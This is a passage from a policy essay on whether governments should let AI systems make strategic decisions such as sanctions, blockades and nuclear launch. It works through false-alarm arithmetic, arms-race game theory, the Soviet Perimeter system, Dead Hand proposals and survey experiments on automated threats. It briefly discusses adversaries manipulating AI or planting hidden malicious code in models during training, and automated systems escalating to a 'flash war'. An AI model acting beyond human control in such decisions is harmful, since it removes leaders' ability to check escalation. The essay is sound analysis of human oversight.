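If that is right, better forecasting alone would not have helped much. The plan could work only if the war was short, and the officers assumed it would be. A planning system given the same assumption by its users could have produced an excellent timetable for reaching Paris without checking whether the war would end there. A person reviewing the plan could question the assumption, but in 1914 most of the people with the authority to do so didn't.

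The cases of 1914 and 2026 show that an error about duration can persist despite expert warnings and, in the case of Hormuz, even when traders have money at stake. We can't infer from them how often governments underestimate a war's length. Some wars end sooner than expected, as the ground campaign against Iraq did in 1991 after about a hundred hours.

### An invented false alarm

The numbers in this example are invented. A warning system reports that a rival has begun to sabotage a country's banking network. The government can break off trade and financial ties with the rival immediately, or it can let officials check the report for a few days. If the alarm is true, waiting costs 1% of a year's GDP. If the alarm is false, breaking off ties immediately costs 5% of GDP in the first year. The loss then shrinks by a fifth each year, to 4% in the second year, 3.2% in the third and so on.

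People usually count a future loss as somewhat smaller than the same loss today, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At a rate of 3%, each year's loss in today's terms is 0.8/1.03, or about 78%, of the previous one. The total is 5/(1 − 0.8/1.03), or about 22.4% of a year's GDP, which is more than four times the first year's loss.

Let p be the chance that the alarm is false. Waiting adds an expected loss of (1 − p) × 1 and avoids one of p × 22.4, so it is the better choice once p is greater than 1/(1 + 22.4), or about 4.3%. If the damage lasted only one year, waiting would be better once p was greater than 1/(1 + 5), or 16.7%. A government could therefore act immediately on a system that was right 85% of the time if the damage lasted one year, but with lasting damage the system would have to be right more than 95.7% of the time.

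This assumes that officials recognise every false alarm. If they catch only half, waiting saves half as much and the threshold rises to about 8.2%. Officials who see only the system's own summary might catch far fewer. They might also reject a true alarm, and the example does not include that loss.

| Assumptions | Cost of waiting if the alarm is true | Loss that waiting prevents if the alarm is false | Waiting pays above this chance of a false alarm |
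|---|---|---|---|
| Damage lasts one year | 1% | 5% | 16.7% |
| Damage halves each year | 1% | 9.7% | 9.3% |
| Damage falls by a fifth each year | 1% | 22.4% | 4.3% |
| Damage falls by a fifth each year; officials catch half the errors | 1% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Damage falls by a fifth each year; delay is ten times as costly | 10% | 22.4% | 30.9% |
| Damage falls by a fifth each year, and so does the damage from delay | 4.5% | 22.4% | 16.7% |

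The threshold depends heavily on how fast the economy recovers. If it recovered as fast as the IMF expects the Gulf to, the threshold would be near the top of the table. If it recovered as slowly as the countries in *The Price of War*, the government should wait even when the system is very reliable. A government will rarely know in advance which rate to expect, and a system acting on its behalf would have to assume one.

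### Why a market has a stop button and a war does not

Automated systems already make costly mistakes quickly in financial markets, and exchanges have learned to contain them. On 6 May 2010, an American investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report of the two US market regulators, the program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing the contracts rapidly among themselves. Volume rose, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points that afternoon, mostly within minutes.

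At 2:45 pm an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and within about half an hour most shares were trading near their earlier prices. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

They could do this because each exchange controlled its own market and every trader had accepted its rules. The companies themselves had also lost nothing, so there was a sensible price to return to. Nobody controls the Strait of Hormuz in that way. Reopening it requires Iran and its enemies to stop fighting, and then shipowners and insurers have to believe the fighting will not resume. On 10 October one tanker crossed the strait, down from eight the day before, after the worst week of tanker attacks that year.

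As a safeguard, a government could allow an AI system to impose only measures that expire after 48 hours unless a minister renews them. This would limit the damage if the system wrongly froze a few accounts. It would help less if the measures targeted a rival state, which might retaliate in the first hour and have no reason to let its own measures expire on the same schedule.

### Sanctions, export controls and blockades

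Before letting AI make strategic decisions about sanctions, export controls and blockades, a government should arguably consider how long the effects would last after it withdrew the measures. These decisions are tempting to automate because such measures can be withdrawn.

Banks already use software to compare payments with sanctions lists. If the software stops an innocent payment, the bank can release it the next day, and the bank sees enough of these mistakes to correct the software. Cutting a large country's banks off from one's currency is harder to undo. That country's companies would look for other ways to pay, and some would keep using them after the sanctions ended. Other governments might also hold fewer reserves in a currency they could be cut off from.

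Speed matters for an asset freeze, because a government that expects a freeze can move its money first. But people can sometimes act quickly enough. In February 2022, Western governments took a few days to agree to immobilise about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. To act faster, a government could have its cabinet choose the targets and conditions in advance, and let software carry out the freeze once a minister gives the order.

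A country that restricts exports can lose customers. In January 1980 President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union after its invasion of Afghanistan. President Reagan lifted the restrictions fifteen months later, but by then the Soviet Union had turned to Argentina and other suppliers, and it kept buying much of its grain from them. Restrictions on advanced technology can have a similar effect if the rival builds its own industry in response, because it won't close its new factories when the restrictions end. An emergency rarely forces a government to impose such controls within the hour, although a rival that expects them may stockpile.

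Blockades are the hardest to undo because they put armed ships close together. Suppose a system ordered the convoy in the earlier example of a blockaded port, and the rival's ships fired on it. The government could recall its escorts that evening, but it could not order merchant ships to return or insurers to lower their prices, and an exchange of fire might already have started a war. If the government took a few days to check the decision first, the ally would lose some trade. That loss would usually be small compared with the harm of a needless battle, unless the ally was close to running out of food or fuel.

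### When waiting is the mistake

Delay can also be ruinous. If a cyberattack is about to disable a country's power stations, or an enemy is about to seize its main port, a few days of checking might cost far more than 1% of GDP. If delay would cost 10%, the government in the example should wait only when the chance of a false alarm is above about 31%. Human review is then worth much less, and a government might reasonably let a machine take defensive steps such as disconnecting a network. It could still leave the decision to strike back to its leaders, since that decision can usually wait a little longer.

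Delay can also cause lasting damage, which is a harder objection for defenders of human control to answer. A state that loses a port, an ally or its lead in an important industry may be poorer for decades, and fear of this is one reason rivals might feel pressure to delegate. If the 1% loss from waiting also fell by only a fifth each year, it would total about 4.5%, and the threshold would return to 16.7%, the same as when neither loss lasted beyond a year. Lasting damage is therefore a reason to wait only if the damage from a wrong action lasts longer than the damage from delay.

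Whether a mistaken action does more lasting damage than a delay varies from case to case. Starting a war usually destroys things that take years to rebuild, while spending two days checking a report rarely causes a country to lose its industrial lead. But a state that spent two days checking every decision could gradually fall behind a rival that never did, even if no single delay mattered much. The argument therefore justifies human control over a few grave decisions better than it justifies human control over everything a government does.

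Critics can also point out that people have chosen long and costly wars without help from machines. Governments did so in 1914, and no public evidence suggests that software made the decision to attack Iran in 2026. Elected leaders also have little incentive to worry about distant costs. *The Price of War* reports that output reaches its lowest point about four years after a war begins, when the leader who started it may have left office.

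This objection weakens the case for relying on leaders alone, but it does not show that a machine would choose better, since the people who build it would set its discount rate and could set it to suit a leader's term. The objection also suggests that the arithmetic of the false alarm applies to human decisions. A president who is 90% sure that a war is necessary should wait for a check if the damage would last for years. Software could do part of that check, for instance by comparing the planned length of the war and the recovery with the historical record. Leaders might not welcome a system that could delay them, but they would lose little by having to read its estimate before signing the order.

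## The view that rivalry will force governments to delegate

A government can safely take two days to check a report only if its rival does not act before then. Some analysts expect rivals to stop allowing that much time. They think AI will speed up war until a state that waits for its leaders to decide loses to one that does not, and that leaders who foresee this will hand decisions to AI even though they would much rather keep them.

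Most people who describe this pressure think it is dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains differing views of it in separate chapters. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, accepts that slow procurement, dislike of risk and a strong preference for human control may hold armed forces back. But he expects the disadvantage of being more cautious than other states to become "intolerable".

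### Less time to decide

A leader whose country came under nuclear attack traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify the warning and choose a response. AI Frontiers reports that hypersonic boost-glide weapons, such as Russia's Avangard and China's DF-27, cut this to less than ten. AI-enabled navigation helps these weapons manoeuvre around sensors, so the defender detects them later, even though they fly little faster than older missiles. The essay concludes that people will make worse decisions in the time left. Someone who thinks rivalry will force governments to delegate could agree, and argue that if people are bound to decide badly in so little time, a machine should decide instead.

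The pressure could also begin in a conventional war. Horowitz explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that armed forces want AI partly so that they can act before an opponent has finished deciding. A nuclear power fighting such an opponent might fear that it would lose, or that its leaders would die, before anyone could make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. This fear could push it towards launch on warning, firing before the incoming missiles land, or towards pre-delegation, giving subordinates the authority to launch in advance. Neither requires AI, but a government that adopts either has already given up much of the deliberation that human control is supposed to protect.

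Brundage's evidence that competition erodes caution comes mainly from AI companies. In their 2025 safety policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said they might relax their safeguards if other companies did. Companies had sometimes held a new model back for many months, but by then they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. Governments are only loosely comparable, because cutting corners on a launch decision puts their own cities at risk, while a company that cuts corners usually risks a faulty product. Companies also hold back sometimes, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

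### The fear of falling behind for good

Governments may also fear that they would never catch up with a rival that led in AI. In earlier arms races, a country could fall behind and still be fairly safe. Britain launched 29 capital ships between 1908 and 1912 and Germany launched 17, yet the German fleet fought the British to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. According to AI Frontiers, which gives these figures, leaders treat falling behind in AI as losing altogether.

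AI might help to build better AI. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney describes how a country that automated AI research could turn a small lead into a very large one, then use it to disrupt its rivals' programmes and build an overwhelming military advantage. Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that, if the United States alone developed superintelligence, China would expect this to end Communist Party rule or China's position as a great power. Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field.

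Fear on this scale can make large risks look acceptable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. Officials who reasoned the same way about AI might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of it to avoid falling behind a rival.

These writers are discussing who builds advanced AI first, and a government could build the best AI without letting it make any decisions. But the same fear could also push a government to delegate. Suppose a cabinet believes that delegating would add a 2% chance of accidental war, and that refusing to delegate would add a 10% chance of permanent subjection to a rival. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, keeping people in control will seem riskier than delegating.

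The second of those numbers may be far too high, at least for a nuclear power. In a chapter of the RAND collection, Fearon notes that North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon infers that even massive AI-driven growth would not let one country conquer another that could destroy its cities. Countries without nuclear weapons have more to fear. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon accepts that the first states to exploit AI on the battlefield might make similar gains.

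The fear can also come from misreading the rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds no obvious sign in China's public statements or actions that it is racing the United States to superintelligence. It adds that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which is odd for a country in an all-out race. But a mistaken fear can still shape policy. In the 1950s Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in bombers and then in missiles, and AI Frontiers counts both beliefs among the causes of the Cuban missile crisis.

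### Horowitz's thesis about second-strike forces

Competition may not push every state equally hard. Horowitz argues that much depends on how far a nuclear power trusts its second-strike capability.

If a state has several missile submarines at sea that it believes no enemy can find, and its sensors report incoming missiles one night, its leader can wait to learn whether the warning is real. The submarines will still be able to retaliate in the morning. A system that fired within seconds would gain this state very little, and it might fire in response to a false alarm.

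Another state has a few dozen missiles at sites that its enemy has probably photographed. If its leader waits and the warning of an attack is real, the state may have no missiles left to fire. Speed matters a great deal to this state, so it might accept a system that is fast but unreliable.

Horowitz concludes that the less confidence a nuclear-armed state has in its second-strike capability, the more likely it is to adopt AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. A state might therefore automate because it believed its missiles were vulnerable, even if they were safe. States could also push each other into automating. If one power used AI to track another's submarines, the second might respond with an automated launch system, whose mistakes could then endanger the first.

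On this reasoning, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted than other nuclear powers, because they may see themselves as highly vulnerable. Russia has a much larger arsenal, but it sees its conventional forces as weaker than those of the United States, so it may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Horowitz thinks this could explain its interest in uncrewed, nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. President Putin described an underwater vehicle of this kind, now called Poseidon, in 2018, though analysts disagree about how close it is to deployment. The United States decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 bomber. China is harder to classify, because its arsenal is about a sixth the size of the American one and its submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, yet its president agreed in 2024 that people should control nuclear weapons.

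Horowitz also suggests that autocracies might accept more risk. An autocrat may worry that an officer who secretly opposes the regime will refuse an order to launch, and software would leave fewer people who could refuse. But the autocrat would still decide whether to launch unless the software could also fire without an order, as in automatic retaliation.

The danger may also change over time. Horowitz describes a pattern in which people overrate a new technology, then trust it too little after accidents or disappointments, and finally learn what it can do. A vulnerable state would be most likely to make a serious mistake early on, when it was frightened enough to want automation and too impressed by the technology to test it properly.

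There is little evidence for or against the thesis, as Horowitz acknowledges. The United States, Britain and France have missile submarines, and all three have said that people will make the key decisions about nuclear weapons. But China has made a similar statement, and there is no public evidence that North Korea has given launch authority to AI. This record fits equally well with the simpler idea that leaders everywhere prefer to keep control.

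A vulnerable state also has other ways to protect itself. It can build more launchers, move them often and surround them with decoys. Fearon mentions putting missile submarines in large inland lakes, such as Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. Such measures give its leaders more time to decide without trusting a machine, though a poor state might find software cheaper than submarines. But if the software fired at the United States by mistake, the retaliation would probably destroy the regime.

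### A game with two states

Suppose two nuclear powers each choose whether to keep strategic decisions with people or delegate them to AI. The payoffs in this example are invented and measure how well a state does overall, counting both its chance of getting its way in a crisis and its risk of an accidental war. If both keep human control, each gets 3. If both delegate, neither is faster and both run a greater risk of accidental war, so each gets 2. If only one delegates, the state that keeps human control is slower and gets 1.

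The outcome depends on the payoff to a state that delegates alone. Suppose speed is decisive and that payoff is 4. Each state then does better by delegating than by showing restraint, whether its rival keeps human control (4 rather than 3) or delegates (2 rather than 1). Both states therefore delegate and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got by keeping human control. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because even a state certain of its rival's restraint would delegate.

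If the system makes enough mistakes to cancel the benefit of its speed, a state that delegates alone gets only 2. Each state then does best by matching its rival, keeping human control if the rival does (3 against 2) and delegating if the rival delegates (2 against 1). Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is mutual delegation, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

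Let q be the chance that the rival keeps human control. Restraint is then worth, on average, 3q + 1 × (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Delegation is worth 2 whatever the rival does, so restraint is at least as good when q is 50% or more.

Secure second-strike forces reduce the harm of being the slower side. If they raise the lone restrainer's payoff from 1 to 1.8, restraint is worth 3q + 1.8 × (1 − q), or 1.8 + 1.2q. This reaches 2 when q is one sixth. As Horowitz's thesis implies, a state that loses less by being slow needs much less trust in its rival.

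| Lone delegator gets | Lone restrainer gets | Best choice | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Delegate, whatever the rival does | No level is enough |
| 4 | 1.8 | Delegate, whatever the rival does | No level is enough |
| 2.8 | 1 | Do what the rival does | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | Do what the rival does | 50% |
| 2 | 1.8 | Do what the rival does | 17% |

Secure forces are not enough to sustain restraint if a state that delegates alone still gets a payoff of 4. But they should also reduce that payoff, because a faster state can take only so much from a rival that can destroy its cities.

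The two states may also differ in how secure they are. Suppose a state that delegates alone gets 2, while a state that keeps human control alone gets 1.8 if it is secure and 1 if it is vulnerable. If each thinks the other is 40% likely to keep human control, the secure state will keep it and the vulnerable state will delegate. The secure state then gets 1.8, when it could have had 3 if its rival had felt safer.

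So far the states have chosen only once. If they expect a series of crises, both can keep showing restraint even when a lone delegator gets 4, provided that each would respond to the other's delegation by delegating from then on. A state that delegates first gets 4 once and 2 in every later crisis, while continued restraint brings 3 each time. If w is the chance that each crisis leads to another, restraint is worth 3/(1 − w) in total and delegating is worth 4 + 2w/(1 − w), so restraint is at least as good when w is 50% or more. The fear of permanent inferiority would undermine this arrangement, because a state that expects the next crisis to settle everything has no later crises to consider. Each state must also be able to tell when the other has delegated, which may be hard.

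### Where speed helps

Whether real states face something like the prisoner's dilemma depends largely on how much they gain from speed. In targeting, they can gain a great deal. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, according to AI Frontiers. Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them, a cycle described in one military analysis as a "90-second war". A force that needed a minister's approval for every shot would have done badly. But nobody had to decide that quickly whether to continue the war. Nuclear weapons don't fit this cycle either, according to the essay, because armed forces mostly choose their targets in advance and the targets are large.

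Speed may matter even less in a confrontation between nuclear powers. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear escalation. The side willing to bid higher usually wins, and bidding a few seconds sooner helps it little. A machine that could not be frightened into backing down might have an advantage, but it would come from commitment rather than speed.

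Speed matters more when an attacker could seize something before the defender responds. Fearon's example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces in the western Pacific. He proposes making American missiles and aircraft harder to find and destroy, using the principles that protect nuclear forces. If enough of them survived the first day, American leaders would have time to decide what to do.

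AI can also give leaders more time. Horowitz notes that software could recognise a missile launch sooner, restoring some of the minutes lost to faster missiles. People would still decide, and would have more time to think carefully. A country that adopts a technology late will also not necessarily lose. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles and preferred muzzle-loaders. Research that Horowitz cites suggests that this probably hurt the Union Army's performance, but the Union still won.

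However, automated weapons can act so quickly that they settle a strategic question before leaders consider it. Brundage warns of a "flash war", a military version of the 2010 stock market crash, in which automated systems react to each other and cause serious harm before people understand what is happening. Suppose two navies let their ships return fire automatically. A faulty sensor on one ship mistakes a drone for a missile, the ship fires, and within minutes each side has lost several vessels. Neither government has delegated the decision to go to war, but both now face public demands for war. Brundage thinks hotlines might be too slow to stop such an exchange, and in 2025 he saw no public evidence of much preparation for a flash war.

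Rivalry gives leaders good reasons to automate their defences, and automated defences can start a war. This version of the competitive argument is more convincing than the prediction that leaders will knowingly hand over the decision to go to war. Governments can reduce the risk by automating only defensive steps, as in the earlier case of a cyberattack. A ship could shoot down an incoming missile automatically but wait for an officer's order to fire back, although in some battles the navy would lose ships because of the delay.

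### Why a rival is also a reason for caution

Rivalry also makes a bad system more dangerous. A rival that learned how the system worked could deceive it, as in the example of the mobilising army, or provoke it. If the system always treated the jamming of three radars as the start of an attack, the rival could jam three radars whenever it wanted a response. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites extensive evidence that clever adversaries can manipulate even the most advanced AI systems.

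Developers could make a system less predictable by adding randomness. Fearon points out that if a general chose between lines of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI could predict the result. A defender could also randomly vary which radars it switched on. But randomness is less useful in strategy than in tactics, because no government would want to decide at random whether to go to war.

A rival might also tamper with the system. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden malicious code while American companies were training their models, or merely claim to have done so. The claim alone could stop the United States from trusting its own AI with sensitive military work. Fearon expects cyberattacks to weaken armed forces' trust in their systems more generally. If neither side can be sure that its systems will work, starting a war becomes riskier, and Fearon thinks this could make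 peace slightly more likely.

These dangers reduce what a state can expect to gain by delegating alone. If they lower that payoff from 4 to below 3, a state that is confident enough that its rival won't delegate has no reason to do so itself.

Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that uncertainty about rivals' abilities and intentions is a greater danger than speed. She would use advanced AI to simulate crises, for example to estimate how sanctions would hurt the country imposing them or how an opponent would interpret a blockade. Competition would then encourage governments to seek better forecasts, and people could still make the decisions. But her proposal requires states to be fairly open about their progress in AI. She acknowledges that this creates a prisoner's dilemma of its own, because a state that is open while its rival is secretive may be at a disadvantage.

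A frightened government may delegate even if these arguments for caution are sound. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that states could become quick to attack in a crisis even if their fear of a first strike was unjustified. A stronger power could try to reduce that fear by not tracking a weaker rival's missiles. Its armed forces would probably object, because they would want to know where the missiles were if war came. The rival also might not believe the tracking had stopped.

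## The view that an automatic threat is more believable

In most arguments for delegating strategic decisions to AI, a government accepts less human control in order to act faster. In one argument, losing control is the purpose, because a rival may give way to a threat that no leader can withdraw. This argument would apply even in a crisis that lasted months and gave everyone time to think.

### Giving up the power to back down

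The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in his work on nuclear weapons in the 1960s. A nuclear power might warn a rival that it will launch if the rival invades a small ally. But if the rival could destroy the threatening state's cities in reply, carrying out the threat would be close to suicide. The rival knows this and may invade anyway. Charles de Gaulle doubted American protection of Europe for the same reason, and asked whether the United States would trade New York for Paris.

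A state can make a threat more believable by giving up its power to back down. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Throwing out the wheel is a commitment device. It fails, and the drivers crash, if the other driver doesn't see it in time to swerve or if both drivers do it.

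Schelling also described a less drastic way to make a threat believable, which *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains with his example of two climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, making an accident more likely, and the other may give in to avoid it. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". A state makes one by raising the risk of nuclear war without deciding to fight.

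Most ways of making a nuclear threat more believable still leave a person to give the order. A president who has publicly staked his reputation on a threat can decide that humiliation is better than death, and an officer with authority to launch can refuse to use it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that automation goes further, because a computer does not take into account whether a launch is suicidal unless someone has programmed it to. They add that people would still have to design the system, switch it on, and perhaps refrain from overriding it.

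The argument supports automation more than it supports AI. A simple fixed rule removes the leader's choice just as well as a trained model does, and it is easier for a rival to understand. AI would mainly help detect when the rival had crossed the line.

### What Perimeter automated

The nearest real precedent is the Soviet Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s. Its designers feared that an American strike would kill the Soviet leaders, or cut them off from their forces, before they could order retaliation. They therefore built well-protected command missiles that would fly over the Soviet missile fields and broadcast launch orders by radio directly to the nuclear missiles, even if the local crews were dead.

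*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test on 13 November 1984. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent part of the codes that unlock the missiles to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to a command missile at Kapustin Yar. That missile relayed the order in flight to an intercontinental missile, which took off towards a test area in Kamchatka.

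Accounts differ on who or what would have ordered the launch of the command missiles in a war. According to Blair, once the General Staff had activated the station, its equipment would produce the launch order itself if its instruments detected a break in communications and nuclear explosions nearby. In his account, a small team was present only to carry out mechanical procedures. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, places three duty officers in the bunker, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man with a launch button.

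In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) describes a larger role for people. The political leadership first had to send a preliminary command. This authorised a reserve command post to order a launch, but only if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Outsiders do not know how much freedom the post's operators had. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode. They would have switched it on in a threatening period and told the adversary, which would have been very close to throwing out the steering wheel. Too few leaders supported the idea, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated this way.

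Part of the confusion may come from the names. Rijmenants (2010) relays a 1995 interview with Vitalii Kataev, a former Soviet defence adviser, who described Dead Hand as one of two triggers for the command missiles. The missiles could therefore have worked without an automatic trigger. Podvig's account deserves more weight on this point because it draws on Soviet documents, while Blair relied on interviews, but Podvig calls the surviving record fragmentary. The current system is even harder to describe. A Russian commander confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, and *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) mentions unconfirmed information that it runs on AI software.

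Perimeter is weak evidence that automatic threats frighten opponents, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. American intelligence tracked the missiles in the 1984 test, but Blair writes that the launches looked unremarkable. When a journalist described the system to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* Others think that Washington found out and then signalled that it would not target the Soviet leaders directly. Either way, Perimeter could have reassured those leaders that they could wait before responding to a warning.

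### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed a similar system for the United States in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. The time for decisions was shrinking, and they feared it could fall to six minutes at most. They listed four ways to respond. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, or adopt a policy of striking first when it learned that an attack was imminent. It could place its own missiles close to its rivals, so that they had equally little time and might agree to arms control. Or it could let AI detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and send the order. They did not insist on the AI option, and acknowledged that AI had failed many times.

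Schelling's reasoning is clearer in the pair's second article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks five years later. In its proposed system, a newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. During an attack, the system would show the president the best-fitting of these responses in manual mode, or carry it out in automatic mode. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary, which Soviet leaders had declined to do. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on what the sensors showed, and a person would step in if they did not.

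This would still give AI some decision-making authority, although Lowther and McGiffin say it avoids doing so because the president has already decided how to respond to each scenario. If a real attack matched none of the scenarios, the system would select the closest one, and that selection could determine how many people died. Algorithms trained on the same simulated attacks might also all make the same mistake.

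The proposed system would also add credibility where the United States needs it least, because rivals already have good reason to believe that a president would retaliate for a nuclear attack on American cities. Automation might still reassure a government that feared its leaders would not survive to give the order. It could make more difference to a threat to launch over a conventional battle in another country, which is much harder to believe.

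### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested a threat of this kind on people in Britain. Their scenario is set in 2030, after the war in Ukraine has ended. Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and his forces have invaded Estonia, which NATO's members have promised to defend. He threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there.

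In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, a computer would make that decision, and Russia's AI systems would launch a nuclear weapon if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and the automated one added that the system was switched on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support Britain crossing it.

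The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 UK citizens. Those who read the automated version put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack 12.3 percentage points higher on average. The share strongly opposed to crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9% to 20%. Automation did not significantly increase respondents' sense of threat from Russia or their support for military spending, so it seemed to have fewer drawbacks for the threatening state than the researchers had expected. But many respondents felt highly threatened by Russia whichever version they read, which left little room for an increase.

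A second study of about 1,060 citizens in February 2024 softened the wording by leaving out the sentences about who would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override. Respondents again found the automated threat more credible. They were also less willing to cross the line, but that difference was not statistically significant.

In October 2024, 117 members of the UK Parliament read both versions in random order. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Yet they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both cases.

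| Sample | Did automation make a Russian nuclear attack seem more likely? | Did it reduce support for crossing the line? | Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | Yes, by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Yes | Not significantly | Yes |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No | Yes, by about 9 points | Not significantly |

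The MPs' answers fit Schelling's theory badly. If automation works by making a threat more believable, the MPs should have found the automated threat more believable before backing down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, because nobody can bargain with a computer, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. That uncertainty would still have put pressure on them. They also suggest that an MP could more easily justify backing down to voters by pointing to something unprecedented, in which case the machine mainly provided a political excuse.

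The wording may also have affected the results. The human-controlled threat concerned attacks on Russian forces in Estonia, while the automated system would respond to any NATO missile launch or deployment of strike aircraft that it detected. Some respondents may have expected a launch because the trigger was broader rather than because a computer controlled it.

In an August 2026 article about the study, Schwartz and Horowitz call the shifts "meaningful but modest" and note that large shares of the MPs and the public did not change their views. In the first study, between 42% and 47% of the public supported crossing the line, depending on the version. MPs filling in a questionnaire also get no advice from generals or calls from the Estonian government, and do not have to live with the result. In a real crisis a few ministers would decide, and they might be more frightened or more stubborn.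 The closest real case the researchers discuss is the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped its nuclear weapons would make India accept the new situation. Sceptics of nuclear blackmail count that as a failure, though no automated system was involved.

### What the threatening state would gain

A nine-point shift might be useful in a negotiation, but it is far too small to justify a machine that would actually start a nuclear war. Suppose a state wants some territory, and its rival would give way to an ordinary nuclear threat half the time. If the rival resists, the leader drops the threat and gains nothing. If automation raises the rival's chance of giving way to 59%, the system launches the other 41% of the time.

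Let V be the value of the territory and N the loss from a nuclear war. The ordinary threat is worth 0.5V on average, and the automatic threat is worth 0.59V − 0.41N. The automatic threat is better only if 0.09V is greater than 0.41N, so the territory must be worth more than 4.6 times the loss from a nuclear war. If a nuclear war is 100 times as bad as going without the territory, the rival would have to give way more than 99.5% of the time for the automatic threat to be better.

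The state could follow the example of Schelling's climbers and build a system that would only sometimes launch if the rival resisted. With a nuclear war still 100 times as bad, the automatic threat would benefit the state if the chance of launch was below about 0.22%, or one in 450. But a rival that knew the chance was so small would probably not be much more frightened than before. The state does best if its rival greatly overestimates the danger, and it can achieve that by bluffing, without any real danger.

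The same arithmetic applies to economic threats, such as cutting off a rival's banks if it blockades a port. Carrying out that threat would also hurt the country making it. With the same invented chances, making the threat automatic is worthwhile only if this harm is less than about 22% of what the country stands to gain. In that case, a rival might well believe the leader without a machine. A parliament could also commit the country without AI by passing a law that imposes the sanctions automatically.

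### Bluffs and false alarms

If bluffing is so attractive, rivals should expect it. The experiments avoided this problem by telling respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real cabinet would have to decide whether to believe a claim it could hardly verify. It might take the claim more seriously from a country that was losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust his officers. A test might help, but observers watched the Soviet test of 1984 without recognising what it was. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the rival need not be certain. A reasonable chance that the system exists may be enough to make a government consider backing down. That chance would seem smaller, though, if governments caught each other bluffing.

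A real system could launch by mistake. This was less likely with Perimeter than its reputation suggests, because its conditions for launch included nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. A false satellite alarm like the one Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983 would not have met that condition by itself. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders also expected to wait for such explosions before ordering retaliation in the ordinary way.

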